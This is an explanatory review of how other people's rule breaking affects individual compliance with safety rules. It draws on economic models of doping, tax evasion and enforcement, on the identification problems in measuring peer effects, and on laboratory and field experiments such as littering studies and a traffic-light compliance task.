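# Peer and competitor effects on individual compliance with safety rules

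## What a peer effect is and why it is hard to measure

A peer effect is a change in a person's behavior caused by what other people do, or what that person believes they do. For safety rules, the question is whether people who learn that others break a rule become more likely to break it too. Economists, psychologists and criminologists have studied this question among taxpayers, students, athletes and workers. If rule breaking spreads, a breach that a manager overlooks does more harm than its immediate effects. Telling people how many of their colleagues comply might also replace some inspections, but only if rule breaking does spread.

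### Whose conduct, and which beliefs

The "others" can be peers or rivals, and writers often don't distinguish the two. A peer is someone in the same situation as the person under study, such as a colleague, classmate or fellow taxpayer, and a peer's gain need not be that person's loss. A rival is a person or firm competing for the same prize, customers or position, so a rival who gains by breaking a rule puts those who follow it at a disadvantage.

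*Economic Analysis of Social Interactions* (Manski, 2000) describes three ways one person's action can affect another's choices. It can change the other person's constraints, meaning the options open to them and what those options cost. It can also change their expectations about what will follow from a choice, or their preferences. A rival's shortcut changes constraints. A haulage firm whose drivers skip their rest breaks can quote lower prices and win contracts from a competitor, whatever the competitor's owner thinks of rest breaks. A colleague's shortcut usually doesn't affect anyone else's pay, so any influence it has is mostly through expectations (the colleague skipped the check and nothing happened) or preferences (skipping it no longer feels shameful). Manski separates expectations from preferences because new information can change what people expect but should not change a simple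 wish to act like everybody else. One person can be both peer and rival, as when two colleagues want the same promotion.

*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) separates descriptive beliefs, about what other people do, from normative beliefs, about what other people approve or disapprove of. An office worker may believe that most colleagues prop open the fire door, and also that most of them would disapprove of it if asked. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls nearly the same pair empirical and normative expectations, according to a review of her book *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Psychologists usually call them descriptive and injunctive norms, and the classic experiments on them are about littering.

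In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (1990), Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren argued that the two kinds of norm influence people in different ways. People follow what most others do because it suggests what is sensible, and they follow what most others approve of to avoid disapproval. The researchers tested the idea on 139 visitors returning to their cars in a hospital garage, which the experimenters had either littered or swept clean. Each visitor found a handbill under the windscreen wiper and no bin nearby. In the littered garage 41% of drivers threw the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% in the clean one, although nearly everybody disapproves of littering.

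Half the drivers had also just watched a stranger, who was a member of the research team, drop a handbill. Drivers who saw this littered more in the dirty garage (54% against 32%) but less in the clean one (6% against 14%). Cialdini and colleagues' explanation was that the falling paper made people look at the floor, where they could see what most drivers did. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but neither difference was significant by itself. Later evidence on the clean-garage result is mixed. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, describes a 2021 replication in which the state of the surroundings again affected littering, but even a single piece of litter could lead people to drop their own. A visible violation may therefore make people notice either that someone has broken the rule or that most people follow it, and it is hard to know in advance which effect will be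 stronger in a given place.

An individual's breach of a safety rule also differs from a company's decision to change the rule. If a warehouse operator drops its seat-belt rule for forklifts because a competitor has none, drivers who then go unbelted are not breaking a rule. A driver who breaks a rule still in force usually acts alone and may hide it. A rule change needs formal approval, and the people who approve it face commercial pressures that the driver may never feel. Findings about individual breaches therefore do not carry over directly to company rule changes, or the reverse.

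All of these distinctions come up together at companies that develop advanced AI. These companies compete to build stronger systems, while their staff apply internal safety policies, which are a company's own rules for testing, securing, monitoring or releasing models. Employees have peers within their company and rivals at others. Some companies' published safety documents also contain competitor clauses, which let the company relax a safeguard because of what a rival has done.

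### How belief and conduct can match without any influence

Suppose a warehouse has forty forklift drivers, half on days and half on nights, who are required to wear seat belts. The safety officer gives them an anonymous questionnaire asking whether they ever skip the belt and how many of the other drivers do. The drivers who skip it give much higher estimates than those who always wear it. The officer concludes that drivers copy what they think others do, and orders posters saying that most drivers wear belts.

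But the questionnaire could have produced the same results even if no driver in the building had ever cared what other drivers did.

One reason is projection, also known as the false consensus effect, in which people tend to assume that others behave as they do. A driver who has never noticed whether other people wear seat belts can still go by their own habit. In *Comfort in big numbers*, Petróczi, Mazanov and colleagues (2008) attribute the effect partly to how people think and partly to what they would like to be true, since a person with something to excuse can take comfort in company. They also report that it appears to persist even when people are given the real statistics and warned about the bias. In their own small pilot survey, nine student-athletes who admitted doping put its prevalence at 35% on average, against 15% among the 76 who did not. If projection explains this gap, the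 athletes' own doping raised their estimates. The reverse is also plausible, as Petróczi and colleagues acknowledge, because a young athlete who thinks everyone dopes may start for that reason. A single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

Sorting also makes peer effects hard to measure. Careless drivers may ask for the night shift because their friends work it, or because nobody there complains about drivers not buckling up. They then accurately report that many of their coworkers don't wear seat belts. Their estimate is high because of the shift they chose, and they would have skipped the belt on any shift.

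Shared circumstances can also look like a peer effect. Suppose the night supervisor never checks belts and the day supervisor does. Every night driver skips the belt more often and also sees more skipping. If the other nineteen drivers left and the supervisor stayed, the remaining driver would behave the same. Economists call both sorting and shared circumstances "correlated effects", and Manski calls them a nonsocial phenomenon because people in the group behave alike without influencing one another.

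The night crew might also have fewer veterans, and veterans might make the people around them more careful by telling stories about accidents, whether or not the veterans wear belts themselves. This is a social influence, but it comes from who the coworkers are, so changing how often they wear belts would not affect it. Manski calls it a contextual interaction. *Peer Effects and Academic Major* (Albert and Wozny, 2021) defines a peer effect to include both the characteristics and the behaviour of a person's close contacts, so a study can report a "peer effect" in this sense without showing that rule breaking spreads.

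### When influence runs both ways

If the drivers do care about one another, a new difficulty arises because each driver belongs to the group that influences them. In a 2006 lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski compared this to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. An observer who knew nothing of optics could not tell whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both, and watching for longer would not help. This is why the difficulty is called the reflection problem.

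A little arithmetic shows how it bites. Suppose a driver's chance of skipping the belt is

chance = a + b × (average on the shift) + c × (1 if the supervisor is lax, otherwise 0).

Here b is the peer effect. If b is 0.5, a rise of 10 percentage points in a shift's average raises each driver's own rate by 5 points. In the records, the average is 10% on the day shift under the strict supervisor and 20% on the night shift under the lax one.

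The values a = 10, b = 0 and c = 10 fit the records with no peer effect, giving 10 on days and 20 on nights. The values a = 5, b = 0.5 and c = 5 fit equally well with a strong peer effect, giving 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 on days and 5 + 0.5 × 20 + 5 = 20 on nights. The records can't distinguish between the two because the shift's average is itself made up of the drivers' own choices. Averaging the equation over a shift and solving gives an average of a/(1 − b) on days and (a + c)/(1 − b) on nights, so the records supply two numbers for three unknowns. Records from a thousand more warehouses with the same two kinds of supervisor would not supply a third number. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, proved the general version and showed that the difficulty remains even if the researcher has measured every circumstance that a group shares.

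The two accounts imply different results from the same training. Suppose the company trains ten of the twenty night drivers, and the training lowers each one's own tendency to skip by 10 points. With no peer effect, the shift's average falls from 20% to 15%. With b = 0.5, it falls to 10%, because the trained drivers' improvement leads the others to skip less, which in turn leads the trained drivers to skip even less. Manski gives the example of tutoring, where helping a few pupils also helps the rest if pupils' results depend on their schoolmates' results, but not if their results are alike because they have the same teachers.

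Measuring a peer effect is even harder if the researcher does not know who a driver's peers are. If the researcher groups the forty drivers by month of birth and regresses each driver's conduct on their group's average, the slope will be exactly one, because each average is calculated from the conduct of the drivers in that group. Grouping by star sign or locker number would also give a slope of one, provided the group averages differ. Manski concluded that a researcher who has only outcome data and guesses at the groups "cannot be proved wrong".

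Researchers can isolate a peer effect when something changes some people's conduct and reaches the others only through them. Suppose the manufacturer replaces stiff buckles on five of the night shift's forklifts, and the other fifteen drivers then start to wear their belts. The repair cannot have affected those fifteen directly. *Who Matters to Whom?* (2026) describes the general requirement as a need for "excluded variation" and sets out ways to build it from the network of connections between people. The method depends on the assumption that the change has no direct effect on the others. That assumption would fail if the repair crew also gave a canteen talk about crushed drivers, because the fifteen would have heard it too.

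### What each kind of study can rule out

**Laboratory experiments** avoid most of these problems because the experimenter decides who sees what and forms the groups by chance, so neither sorting nor a lax supervisor can produce a difference between them. In the task that Gächter and colleagues used, a participant moves a circle across a screen to a red traffic light, where the rule is to wait for green, while a stake of 20 money units shrinks by one unit per second. The participant is alone and anonymous, and a breach harms nobody, which leaves respect for the rule and beliefs about other people as reasons to wait. Among 2,762 participants who first answered questions about what waiting would cost, 58% waited. The team also elicited what participants would do at different levels of compliance by others, to identify conditional rule-followers, who keep a rule only if they believe that enough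 others keep it. However, the groups in such experiments are artificial, as Manski notes, and strangers on a website cannot make each other's working lives pleasant or miserable.

**Field experiments** apply the same control in places where people would be anyway, like the hospital garage, which answers part of that objection. They rule out sorting if chance or a fixed schedule decides who gets which treatment, but they leave it uncertain why people reacted. Drivers might litter more in a dirty garage because others evidently do, or because one more handbill does little damage there. The garage experiment could begin to separate these explanations only because it added the littering stranger.

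In a natural experiment, the random variation comes from a process the researchers don't control. The US Air Force Academy randomly assigns new students to squadrons that live, train and study together, and Albert and Wozny used this to test whether first-year students drift towards the subjects popular among third-years in their squadron. Random assignment rules out sorting because students don't choose their squadrons. Reflection is also ruled out because the third-years had declared their subjects before the newcomers arrived. A subject's overall popularity among third-years made no difference, but its popularity among those with the best grades had a slight effect. A 1% rise in that popularity raised the chance that a first-year chose the subject by about 0.03%, while the same rise among third-years with the worst grades lowered it by about as much. Other influences shared by a squadron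 can remain despite random assignment, and Albert and Wozny give group leadership as an example.

**Company records** show what people did and when, without relying on their honesty. The dates help with the reflection problem because, as *Friends, Key Players and the Adoption and Use of Experience Goods* (2024) points out, a friend's purchase last week can influence mine today, but not the reverse. *Causal Peer Effect Analysis with Irreversible Decisions* (2025) also builds a method on knowing who acted first. However, the order of events does not rule out shared circumstances. If a lax supervisor arrives in March, the boldest drivers may stop wearing seat belts that week and the timid ones in April, which will look like contagion in the records. Records of rule breaking also usually contain only the breaches somebody noticed.

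Another partial remedy is to measure peers' characteristics before the group forms. *Peer Effects in Labor Market Training* (2022) does this with the job prospects of people on training courses, but this method cannot separate the influence of peers' behaviour from that of their characteristics.

Surveys are the most direct way to learn what people believe about others. Manski argues that economists are wrong to distrust them, because respondents give coherent and useful answers about their expectations. But a single survey rules out few explanations for a link between beliefs and conduct. Projection, sorting and shared circumstances can each produce the pattern in the safety officer's questionnaire. Repeated surveys of the same people, with beliefs measured before conduct, give better evidence of cause.

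**Insider accounts**, such as a former employee's testimony or an interview with a safety manager, can show that something happened at least once, and sometimes how. For example, an account might describe a manager who waived a test and gave a rival's launch date as the reason. No other source comes as close to the moment of decision. But these accounts can't show how often such things happen, and the person giving one may have left on bad terms or have a reputation to protect.

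## Models of how others' rule breaking changes one's own

When others break a rule, the choice facing someone who still follows it can change in at least four ways. A rival's breach may raise or lower what the person would gain by breaking the rule. The person may revise their estimate of the chance of getting caught. They may decide that too few people follow the rule for them to continue, or they may no longer feel guilty about breaking it. Only the first effect requires a rival. Economists and sociologists have modeled all four, and because the models make different predictions, experiments can sometimes show which effect is at work.

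### The doping game

Two equally good athletes compete for a prize V, and each secretly decides whether to dope. If both dope or neither does, each has an even chance of winning. If only one dopes, that athlete wins with probability a, which is above one half.

If an athlete thinks the rival is clean, doping raises the chance of winning from ½ to a, so it is worth (a − ½)V, where V is the prize. If the athlete thinks the rival is doping, doping raises the chance from 1 − a to ½, which is also worth (a − ½)V. With a prize of 100 and a = 0.8, doping is worth 30 in both cases.

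An athlete who cares only about the prize therefore makes the same choice whether or not the rival dopes. Doping raises their expected winnings by 30 in either case, from 50 to 80 against a clean rival and from 20 to 50 against a doping one. They will dope if doping costs less than 30, counting health, money and the risk of a ban, and stay clean if it costs more. A doping rival still harms them, because their expected winnings are 30 lower whether or not they dope.

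The philosopher Gunnar Breivik was the first to describe doping as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off, in 1987. *The doping dilemma is not the only dilemma in sport* (Haugen, 2023) restates a version first published in 2004. In this model a lone doper always wins, so doping is worth half the prize. The expected loss from doping is the chance of exposure multiplied by the harm that exposure does. If the prize is more than twice that loss, both athletes dope, and each still has an even chance of winning but now also risks exposure. Haugen thinks this condition holds easily in top-level sport, where a few people earn a great deal and most earn almost nothing, but rarely in a competitive market, where profits are too thin. It would presumably hold more easily for companies competing for one dominant position.

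An athlete's beliefs about a rival start to matter once the downside of doping depends on what the rival does. An athlete might feel worse about cheating a clean opponent than about matching one who dopes. For illustration, suppose the downside is 40 if the athlete thinks the rival is clean and 25 if they think the rival dopes, with the other numbers unchanged. Since doping gains 30 in either case, the net result is a loss of 10 against a clean rival and a gain of 5 against a doping rival. If q is the believed chance that the rival dopes, the athlete expects to benefit from doping when 5q is more than 10(1 − q), or when q is above two thirds.

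Two outcomes are now stable. If both athletes expect a clean contest, both stay clean and each has an expected payoff of 50. If both expect doping, both dope and each has an expected payoff of 25. Only the athletes' expectations differ between the two cases.

*The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game Reconsidered* (Eber, 2008) arrives at this structure by adding fair-play norms to Haugen's game. In some cases the norms turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where cooperation is best for both sides but only if both can count on it. *Doping and Fair Play* (Eber, 2009) describes the athletes in such a game as "conditional cooperators". In Eber's version, unlike the calculation above, an athlete who thinks the rival equally likely to dope or stay clean does better by doping. With costs of 40 and 25, that athlete does better by staying clean, because doping is the better choice only if the believed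 chance that the rival dopes is above two thirds. If the cost of cheating a clean rival fell from 40 to 32, that threshold would fall to two sevenths, or about 29%, and the same athlete would dope.

Cartwright (2019), in *Guilt Aversion and Reciprocity in the Performance-Enhancing Drug Game*, compares two motives that may make athletes respond to different beliefs about their rivals. An athlete who wants to treat rivals as those rivals treat others responds to beliefs about how many of them dope. An athlete who wants to avoid guilt responds to what they think rivals expect of them. Telling athletes that doping is rare would directly address the first motive, but it would affect the second only if it also changed what they thought rivals expected.

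### More than two contestants

The two-person result that money alone does not make beliefs matter depends on there being one winner and one loser. Suppose three equal athletes compete, and anyone who dopes always beats anyone who does not. The gain from doping, as a share of one prize, is then:

| Rivals who dope | One prize | Two equal prizes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| One | 1/2 | 1/2 |
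| Two | 1/3 | 2/3 |

When three athletes compete for one prize, a clean athlete with two clean rivals wins a third of the time, and doping makes victory certain. Once a rival dopes, a clean athlete has no chance, and doping gives only a chance shared with the other dopers, which shrinks as more rivals dope. With two prizes, a clean athlete with clean rivals already has a two-thirds chance, so doping adds only a third. If one rival dopes and takes a prize, the other two athletes compete for the second, and an athlete who stays clean has a one-half chance. If both rivals dope, a clean athlete gets nothing and a doper has a two-thirds chance.

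The same arithmetic works for any number of contestants. Let n athletes compete for m equal places, and let k of one athlete's rivals dope. While k is smaller than m, doping raises that athlete's chance of a place by (n − m)/(n − k), which rises with k. Once k reaches m, the gain is m/(k + 1), which falls as k rises. With ten athletes and eight places, the gain is 20 percentage points when no rival dopes, 89 when eight do, and 80 when all nine do. With two places, it is 80 points when no rival dopes, 89 when one does, and 20 when all nine do. Rivals' cheating therefore mostly increases the pressure to cheat when there are places for most contestants, and mostly reduces it when few can win. Staff at a company that dismisses its lowest-ranked tenth every year would feel more pressure to cheat as their colleagues cheated, but ten people competing for one promotion would mostly feel less.

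These differences change which outcomes are stable. Suppose each prize is worth 100 and doping costs a fixed 45. With one prize, two of the three athletes dope. Doping raises each doper's expected winnings by 50, but would raise the third athlete's by only 33. With two prizes, either nobody dopes or everybody does. Doping raises an athlete's expected winnings by only 33 if both rivals are clean, but by 67 if both dope. Financial motives alone can therefore produce two stable outcomes, which required a sense of fair play in the two-person game.

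In *The Multi-Player Performance-Enhancing Drug Game*, Haugen, Nepusz and Petróczi (2013) proved that either everyone dopes or nobody does in this kind of contest, as in the two-person game, if the value of each rank falls in equal steps and all athletes face the same expected penalty. The sums above show why. A first prize of 2 and a second prize of 1 amount to the one-prize contest plus the two-prize contest, and the gains from doping in the two columns add up to 1 in every row. With unequal steps, Haugen and colleagues found many more possible outcomes, including some where part of the field dopes and the rest does not.

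They also found that the range of conditions with such mixed outcomes widens as the number of contestants grows. Their example is cross-country skiing, which has replaced many staggered starts with mass starts. More skiers now have a realistic chance in each race, which should make doping harder to predict. They acknowledge that the model is simple. All athletes are equally good, there is only one drug, which always works, and nobody moves up a rank when a doper is disqualified. They don't recommend making prizes more equal to curb doping, because spectators pay to see athletes try hard.

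Berentsen (2002), in *The Economics of Doping*, found that equally able opponents either both dope or both stay clean, as in the simple game, but that a favorite and an underdog behave differently. Suppose the favorite wins 70% of the time if both are clean or both dope. Doping alone raises this to 80%, and an underdog who dopes alone wins 60% of the time instead of 30%. For a prize of 100, doping raises the underdog's expected winnings by 30 against a clean favorite but only 10 against one who dopes. It raises the favorite's by 10 against a clean underdog and 30 against one who dopes.

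If doping costs 18, the favorite wants to dope only if the underdog probably will, and the underdog only if the favorite probably won't. No fixed pair of choices is therefore stable, and in equilibrium both athletes choose at random. The favorite dopes 60% of the time, the underdog dopes 40% of the time, and the favorite wins 68.8% of contests, slightly fewer than if doping were impossible. Berentsen showed that, over a range of values, the favorite dopes more than the underdog yet wins less often than it would without doping. Because expecting a rival to dope encourages the favorite to dope and discourages the underdog, a survey that pooled the two groups might find no link between beliefs and doping even if every athlete were responding to their rival.

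Drug tests can give an underdog more reason to dope. Without tests, an underdog who could not win even by doping has no reason to dope. With tests, the favorite may be disqualified, and the underdog would then get the prize. Berentsen proposed punishing a winner who tests positive more heavily than a loser who does, and found that this could keep both athletes clean where equal penalties failed.

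### The chance of getting caught

The usual economic model of law enforcement has no rival in it. A person breaks a rule if

gain > believed chance of getting caught × penalty.

Suppose a truck driver values skipping a rest break at $30 and the fine is $500. If the driver thinks the chance of getting caught is 10%, the expected fine is $50, so the driver takes the break. If the driver then sees colleagues skip breaks for months without being caught and lowers the estimate to 5%, the expected fine falls to $25, which is less than $30, so the driver skips the break.

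In this account, if several colleagues are fined, the driver should raise the estimated chance of detection and become more careful, even though the fines also reveal that many drivers were breaking the rule. A driver who simply copies the majority would instead become more likely to break it. Rincke and Traxler (2009), in *Enforcement Spillovers*, studied unpaid television license fees, using snowfall to isolate the effect of local inspections. On average, for every three households that inspectors caught, one more household in the area began to comply. Beliefs about detection can explain this, whereas copying would predict the reverse. The account also implies that colleagues' conduct should make no difference to a driver who already knows the exact chance of detection.

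Other people's violations can change the actual chance of being punished as well as the perceived one. In *Breaking the law when others do* (Ferrer, 2010), enforcement becomes less effective as violators multiply, so each violator lowers the risk for the rest. In a hypothetical example, an inspector can process ten offenders a day, breaking the rule gains each offender $30, and the fine is $100. With twenty offenders, each has a one-in-two chance of a fine and an expected loss of $50, which is more than the gain. With fifty, the chance falls to one in five and the expected loss to $20, so breaking the rule becomes worthwhile. The break-even point is about 33 offenders. People have a reason to stop when there are fewer offenders than that and a reason to join when there are more, even if nobody cares what others think.

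Inspectors may react to rule breaking too. Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp (2016) describe models in which a testing agency tries to catch dopers without wasting tests on clean athletes. If either side made a fixed choice, the other would exploit it, so the models predict an intermediate level of doping.

The formula is well known to overpredict tax evasion. If a taxpayer who gets caught pays the tax plus an equal amount as a penalty, hiding the first dollar of income is profitable on average whenever the chance of an audit is below one half. Most countries audit far fewer than half of taxpayers. The formula therefore predicts that almost everybody hides at least a little income, but in many countries most people don't, as Traxler (2009) points out in *Social norms and conditional cooperative taxpayers*.

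### Thresholds

Conditional rule-following can also be written as a formula. Each person has a threshold t, and keeps the rule if

believed share of others who keep it ≥ t.

Someone with a threshold of zero always complies, and someone with a threshold above 100% never does. In the traffic-light task that Gächter and colleagues used, 20% of participants complied whatever others did, 34% never complied, and 31% had a threshold in between.

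*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, shows how individual thresholds shape a group's choices between two options, such as following or breaking a rule. Here, a person's threshold is the number of others who must break the rule before that person does. Suppose that one of the forty forklift drivers skips the seat belt whatever the others do, a second skips it once one other driver does, a third once two others do, and so on up to the last, who skips it only once all 39 others have. The first driver's breach sets off the second, the second sets off the third, and so on until nobody wears a belt. If the second driver instead needs to see two others skip, the first driver still goes unbelted, but the other 39 stay buckled.

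The drivers' average threshold is almost the same in the two warehouses, so a safety officer who surveyed attitudes and reported the average would see no difference between a warehouse where everybody breaks the rule and one where a single driver does. People who always comply or always break the rule, whatever others do, limit how far a change in behavior can spread. The officer would therefore learn more from the number of people who always comply than from the average.

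If thresholds are fixed, as in this simple form, raising the reward for a breach should not affect conditional rule-followers, because they respond only to what others do.

### Moral costs that fall as violations spread

Guilt gives a different answer about rewards. Suppose a person breaks a rule if

gain > θ × c(n),

where θ is how deeply the person has absorbed the rule, n is the share of people who break it, and c(n) is the strength of the norm, which weakens as n rises. This also produces a threshold, but one that moves with the stakes. If a breach causes someone guilt worth 100 − 80n, a gain of 40 will tempt them once more than 75% of others break the rule, and a gain of 60 will do so once more than half do. An experimenter can therefore vary the reward and see whether the tipping point shifts.

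Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021), in *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior*, built a related model in which people are less reluctant to lie when they believe a larger share of others lie. In the model, learning how many others lie changes people's behavior only if it corrects a mistaken belief. People who had overestimated lying become more honest and people who had underestimated it become less honest. These changes can cancel out, so an experiment that reports only the average may find that information has no effect. The model also implies that information should magnify any effect that payoffs have on lying, but payoffs and information did not interact in their experiment.

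Traxler applied the idea to tax evasion. Taxpayers hide income if the value of hiding the first dollar, which depends on the tax rate, the chance of an audit and the penalty, exceeds their moral cost. In equilibrium, if taxpayers expect a share n of the population to cheat, a share n must actually cheat. More than one share can meet this condition, as an invented example shows. Suppose the first hidden dollar is worth 0.3 and a taxpayer's moral cost is θ × c(n), where θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and c(n) = 1 − 0.8n. Taxpayers then cheat if their θ is below 0.3/(1 − 0.8n). If everyone expects half the population to cheat, the cut-off is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and half do. If everyone expects all the others to cheat, the cut-off is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, which is above everyone's θ, so they all cheat.

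The tipping point is 75%. If people believe that between 50% and 75% cheat, they overestimate the actual share, and evasion gradually falls to 50% as they learn this. If they believe that fewer than 50% cheat, they underestimate it, and evasion rises to 50%. Above 75%, evasion gradually rises until everybody cheats. Traxler uses the possibility of more than one stable level of evasion to explain why tax evasion differs so much between places with similar audits and penalties. *Crime, Punishment and Social Norms* also makes the strength of a norm depend on how many people obey it, and allows for several levels of crime under the same sanctions.

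A stricter policy can backfire in this setting. Suppose more frequent audits cut the value of hiding the first dollar from 0.30 to 0.28. If taxpayers are well informed, the share of evaders falls from 50% to about 42%. But if the government presents the audits as a response to rampant cheating, and taxpayers conclude that 90% of the country evades, the cut-off becomes 0.28/0.28 = 1 and everybody evades, which confirms the belief that cheating is rampant. Traxler advises governments to present extra audits as a way to improve an already high level of compliance.

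Traxler also let people care more about some groups than about others. The moral cost then depends on a weighted average of the norm's strength across groups, with the most weight on groups that people look to as examples. If enforcement weakens for one of these groups, evasion also rises in other groups whose audits have not changed. In a company, the equivalent would be senior staff whose breaches influence others more than a trainee's do.

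This model has the same structure as the doping game with costs of 40 and 25. In both, a breach has a lower cost for people who think others are doing it, and those beliefs can be self-fulfilling. But the reason for the lower cost affects who responds. If tax evasion spreads only because people feel less guilty, a taxpayer who feels no guilt should not respond to other people's evasion, whereas in Ferrer's model that taxpayer would respond as readily as anyone.

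### The social multiplier

In the example of the night-shift forklift drivers, training had twice its direct effect because the drivers influenced one another. The social multiplier is this ratio of total to direct effect. In a general form of the seat-belt equation, each person's rate of rule breaking is

own tendency + β × the group's average rate,

where β is the response to the average. Averaging over the group, as before, makes the group average equal to the average tendency divided by 1 − β. A policy that lowers everyone's own tendency by one point therefore lowers the group's average by 1/(1 − β) points. If β is 0.5 the multiplier is 2. The policy's first point of improvement leads to another half point as people respond to one another, then a quarter, and so on, and the total approaches two.

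Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman (2002) note in *The Social Multiplier* that the multiplier is seldom large unless β is about a third or more. It is 1.11 when β is 0.1, 1.5 when β is one third, and 5 when β is 0.8. A large multiplier also requires workers to respond to what their colleagues do. If they respond instead to colleagues' fixed traits, such as age or experience, training one worker does not set off a chain of changes, and the multiplier is only 1 + β, or 1.8 instead of 5 when β is 0.8.

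Researchers can estimate the multiplier by measuring how strongly some cause is related to conduct among whole groups and dividing that by how strongly it is related among individuals. The estimate is lower in small groups because part of each person's influence on the others returns to that person and is already included in the individual figure. With β at 0.5, the ratio is 1.5 for a pair, 1.8 for a group of five and 1.95 for a group of twenty.

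Sorting can distort the comparison in either direction. Glaeser and colleagues applied the comparison to crime, using the age and other characteristics of a population to predict its crime rate, and obtained multipliers of 1.7 for US counties, 2.8 for states and 8.2 for the whole country. Taken literally, the national figure would mean that β is nearly 0.9, but they did not believe that people influence each other that much. The multiplier that economists have estimated for cheating at US military academies is more informative because random assignment removes the sorting.

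A constant β below 1 allows only one stable outcome. For there to be two, the response must vary with the level of violation and exceed one for one at some level, as it does in the tax example. Near the 50% state, a rise of three points in the believed share of evaders increases actual evasion by about two points, so β is two thirds and the multiplier is 3. At the tipping point, a rise of two points increases it by three, so evasion keeps growing. Glaeser and Scheinkman, in *Non-Market Interactions*, add that people must not differ too much from one another. If their thresholds are spread widely enough, the response never exceeds one for one.

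Glaeser and Scheinkman also showed that one cannot tell from data whether a group has two stable outcomes or a single outcome and a large multiplier. But a manager or a tax authority would need different policies in the two cases. In the tax example, a single campaign that persuaded a country of universal evaders that only 70% were cheating could bring evasion down to 50%, and it would stay there after the campaign ended. If there were just a multiplier, the improvement would last only as long as the campaign.

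## Laboratory experiments on seeing others break a rule

A driver who stops wearing a seat belt after seeing colleagues go without may think a fine is less likely, may feel less guilty, or may just want to do what most people do. In the basic version of the traffic-light task, nobody punishes a breach and participants don't compete with each other. If they still break the rule more often after watching others break it, the reason can't be a lower chance of punishment or a rival's advantage.

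### Obeying a pointless rule alone

The 20 money units at stake are worth a dollar in total, and the light turns green after 12 seconds. Someone who waits for green earns about 35 cents, and someone who goes straight through earns about 85 cents. Both also get a fixed 50 cents for taking part. Gächter and colleagues ran the task and several variants between 2014 and 2018 with 14,034 people, nearly all of them Americans who do small paid jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

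The 58% figure comes from people who had first answered two questions about what each choice would earn. Among 4,970 people who did not get these questions, 70% waited, so part of the obedience may come from people who had not worked out what it cost them. The traffic light itself mattered little, since 60% waited when the researchers replaced it with a gray area and a cross and told people to wait until the cross disappeared. Among 103 students in a laboratory in Nottingham, 60% also waited.

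One repetition, in 2021, had a very different result, with only 25% of 381 participants waiting. Gächter and colleagues report that 60% of the participants had internet addresses that suggested they were disguising their location, and that 40% said they had done a similar task before. Only 40 people in the traffic-light version passed both checks, so the researchers set the result aside. Later work on a different website supports that decision. In *The Resilience of Rule Compliance in a Polarized Society*, Suri, Gächter and colleagues (2026) gave 8,340 Americans a similar task in which coins vanish one by one and the rule is to wait for a minus sign to become a plus. When the experimenter set the rule, 57.8% obeyed.

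Suri and colleagues also varied who set the rule. Compliance was 52.6% when the rule came from a supporter of the participant's own political party and 52.3% when it came from a supporter of the opposing one. Compliance differed more by how close participants felt to the rule-setter. Of those who felt close, 56% obeyed, compared with 50% of those who felt distant. The researchers did not assign these feelings at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that explain the gap.

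### What people say they would do

To find out how many people keep a rule only if others do, Gächter and colleagues had about 160 participants choose between waiting and going in five situations. The share of other participants who waited was 0–20% in the first, 21–40% in the second, and so on up to 81–100%. Each participant's choice in the situation that matched what others had really done determined their pay.

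If almost nobody else complied, 28.5% chose to wait, compared with 56% if almost everybody did. More than half gave the same answer whatever others did, with 20% waiting in all five situations and 34% in none. Another 31% were conditional rule-followers, and 15% gave answers that fit no threshold, such as waiting when few others did but not when many did.

A parallel group answered the same question about disapproval. The share who waited rose from 35% when the share of people who disapproved of a breach was in the lowest band to 56% when it was in the highest. This rise was smaller than the one for conduct, and the difference between the two slopes was only just statistically significant.

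The two end points give a rough measure of how strongly people respond to one another. The believed share of compliers rises by 80 points from the middle of the lowest band to the middle of the highest, while actual compliance rises by 27.5 points. Each extra point of belief therefore adds about 0.34 points of compliance. This implies a social multiplier of about 1.5, so an intervention that directly prevented ten breaches would prevent about fifteen in all if people could see what others did.

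A slope of 0.34 is also well below the one-for-one response needed for two stable outcomes. The response could be that steep only if most of the 27.5-point rise happened within a single band.

However, stated answers may not be a good guide to behavior. A separate group of 95 people, paid for accuracy, guessed how many participants had waited at the light, and their median guess was 60%, close to the truth. If people expect 60% to wait, the stated answers imply that about 46% would wait, but 58% did. Respondents also answered the same question five times, with only the share of compliers changing, so they may reasonably have concluded that the share was supposed to matter.

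### Watching others

Gächter and colleagues therefore also showed people what others did. In this experiment, 7,732 participants did the task three times, the first and third times alone. In the second round, most saw between one and six other circles, which replayed the moves of real earlier participants. The researchers varied how many circles appeared and how many jumped the light. In a comparison group that saw no circles, 77% waited in the second round. This is higher than 58% partly because the group included both people who got the questions about pay and people who did not, and partly because both kinds obeyed more on their second try.

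A participant whose only companion jumped the light was 14 percentage points less likely to wait than one who saw nobody. The researchers summarize the effect of one violator among two or more companions as a fall of around 8 points, but their detailed figures are slightly smaller. Compliance fell by 7 or 8 points when the violator appeared with one to three compliant peers, 6 points with four and 3 points with five. None of these falls was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Larger shares of violators clearly lowered compliance, and only 55% of participants waited when all six circles jumped the light. Compliance depended on the share of violators but not on the number of people on the screen.

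Seeing peers follow the rule had a much smaller effect than seeing them break it. When every visible peer waited, compliance was 2 to 6 percentage points above the 77% baseline, and none of these increases was statistically significant either. Based on participants' stated answers, the increase should have been about 14 points if they started out believing that 60% of others wait.

This asymmetry between bad and good examples depends partly on what people already expect. People with nobody in view probably assume that most others wait, especially if they have just waited themselves, so seeing peers wait on the screen only confirms their expectation. A compliant peer made more difference among violators. Compliance was 22 points below the baseline when all six peers jumped the light and 14 points below when five did and one waited. In smaller groups made up entirely of violators, replacing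 one with a compliant peer raised compliance by 5 to 12 points. Each of these figures has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it holds, telling warehouse drivers that 95% of their colleagues wear seat belts would do little where they already assume this, but more where they think nobody does.

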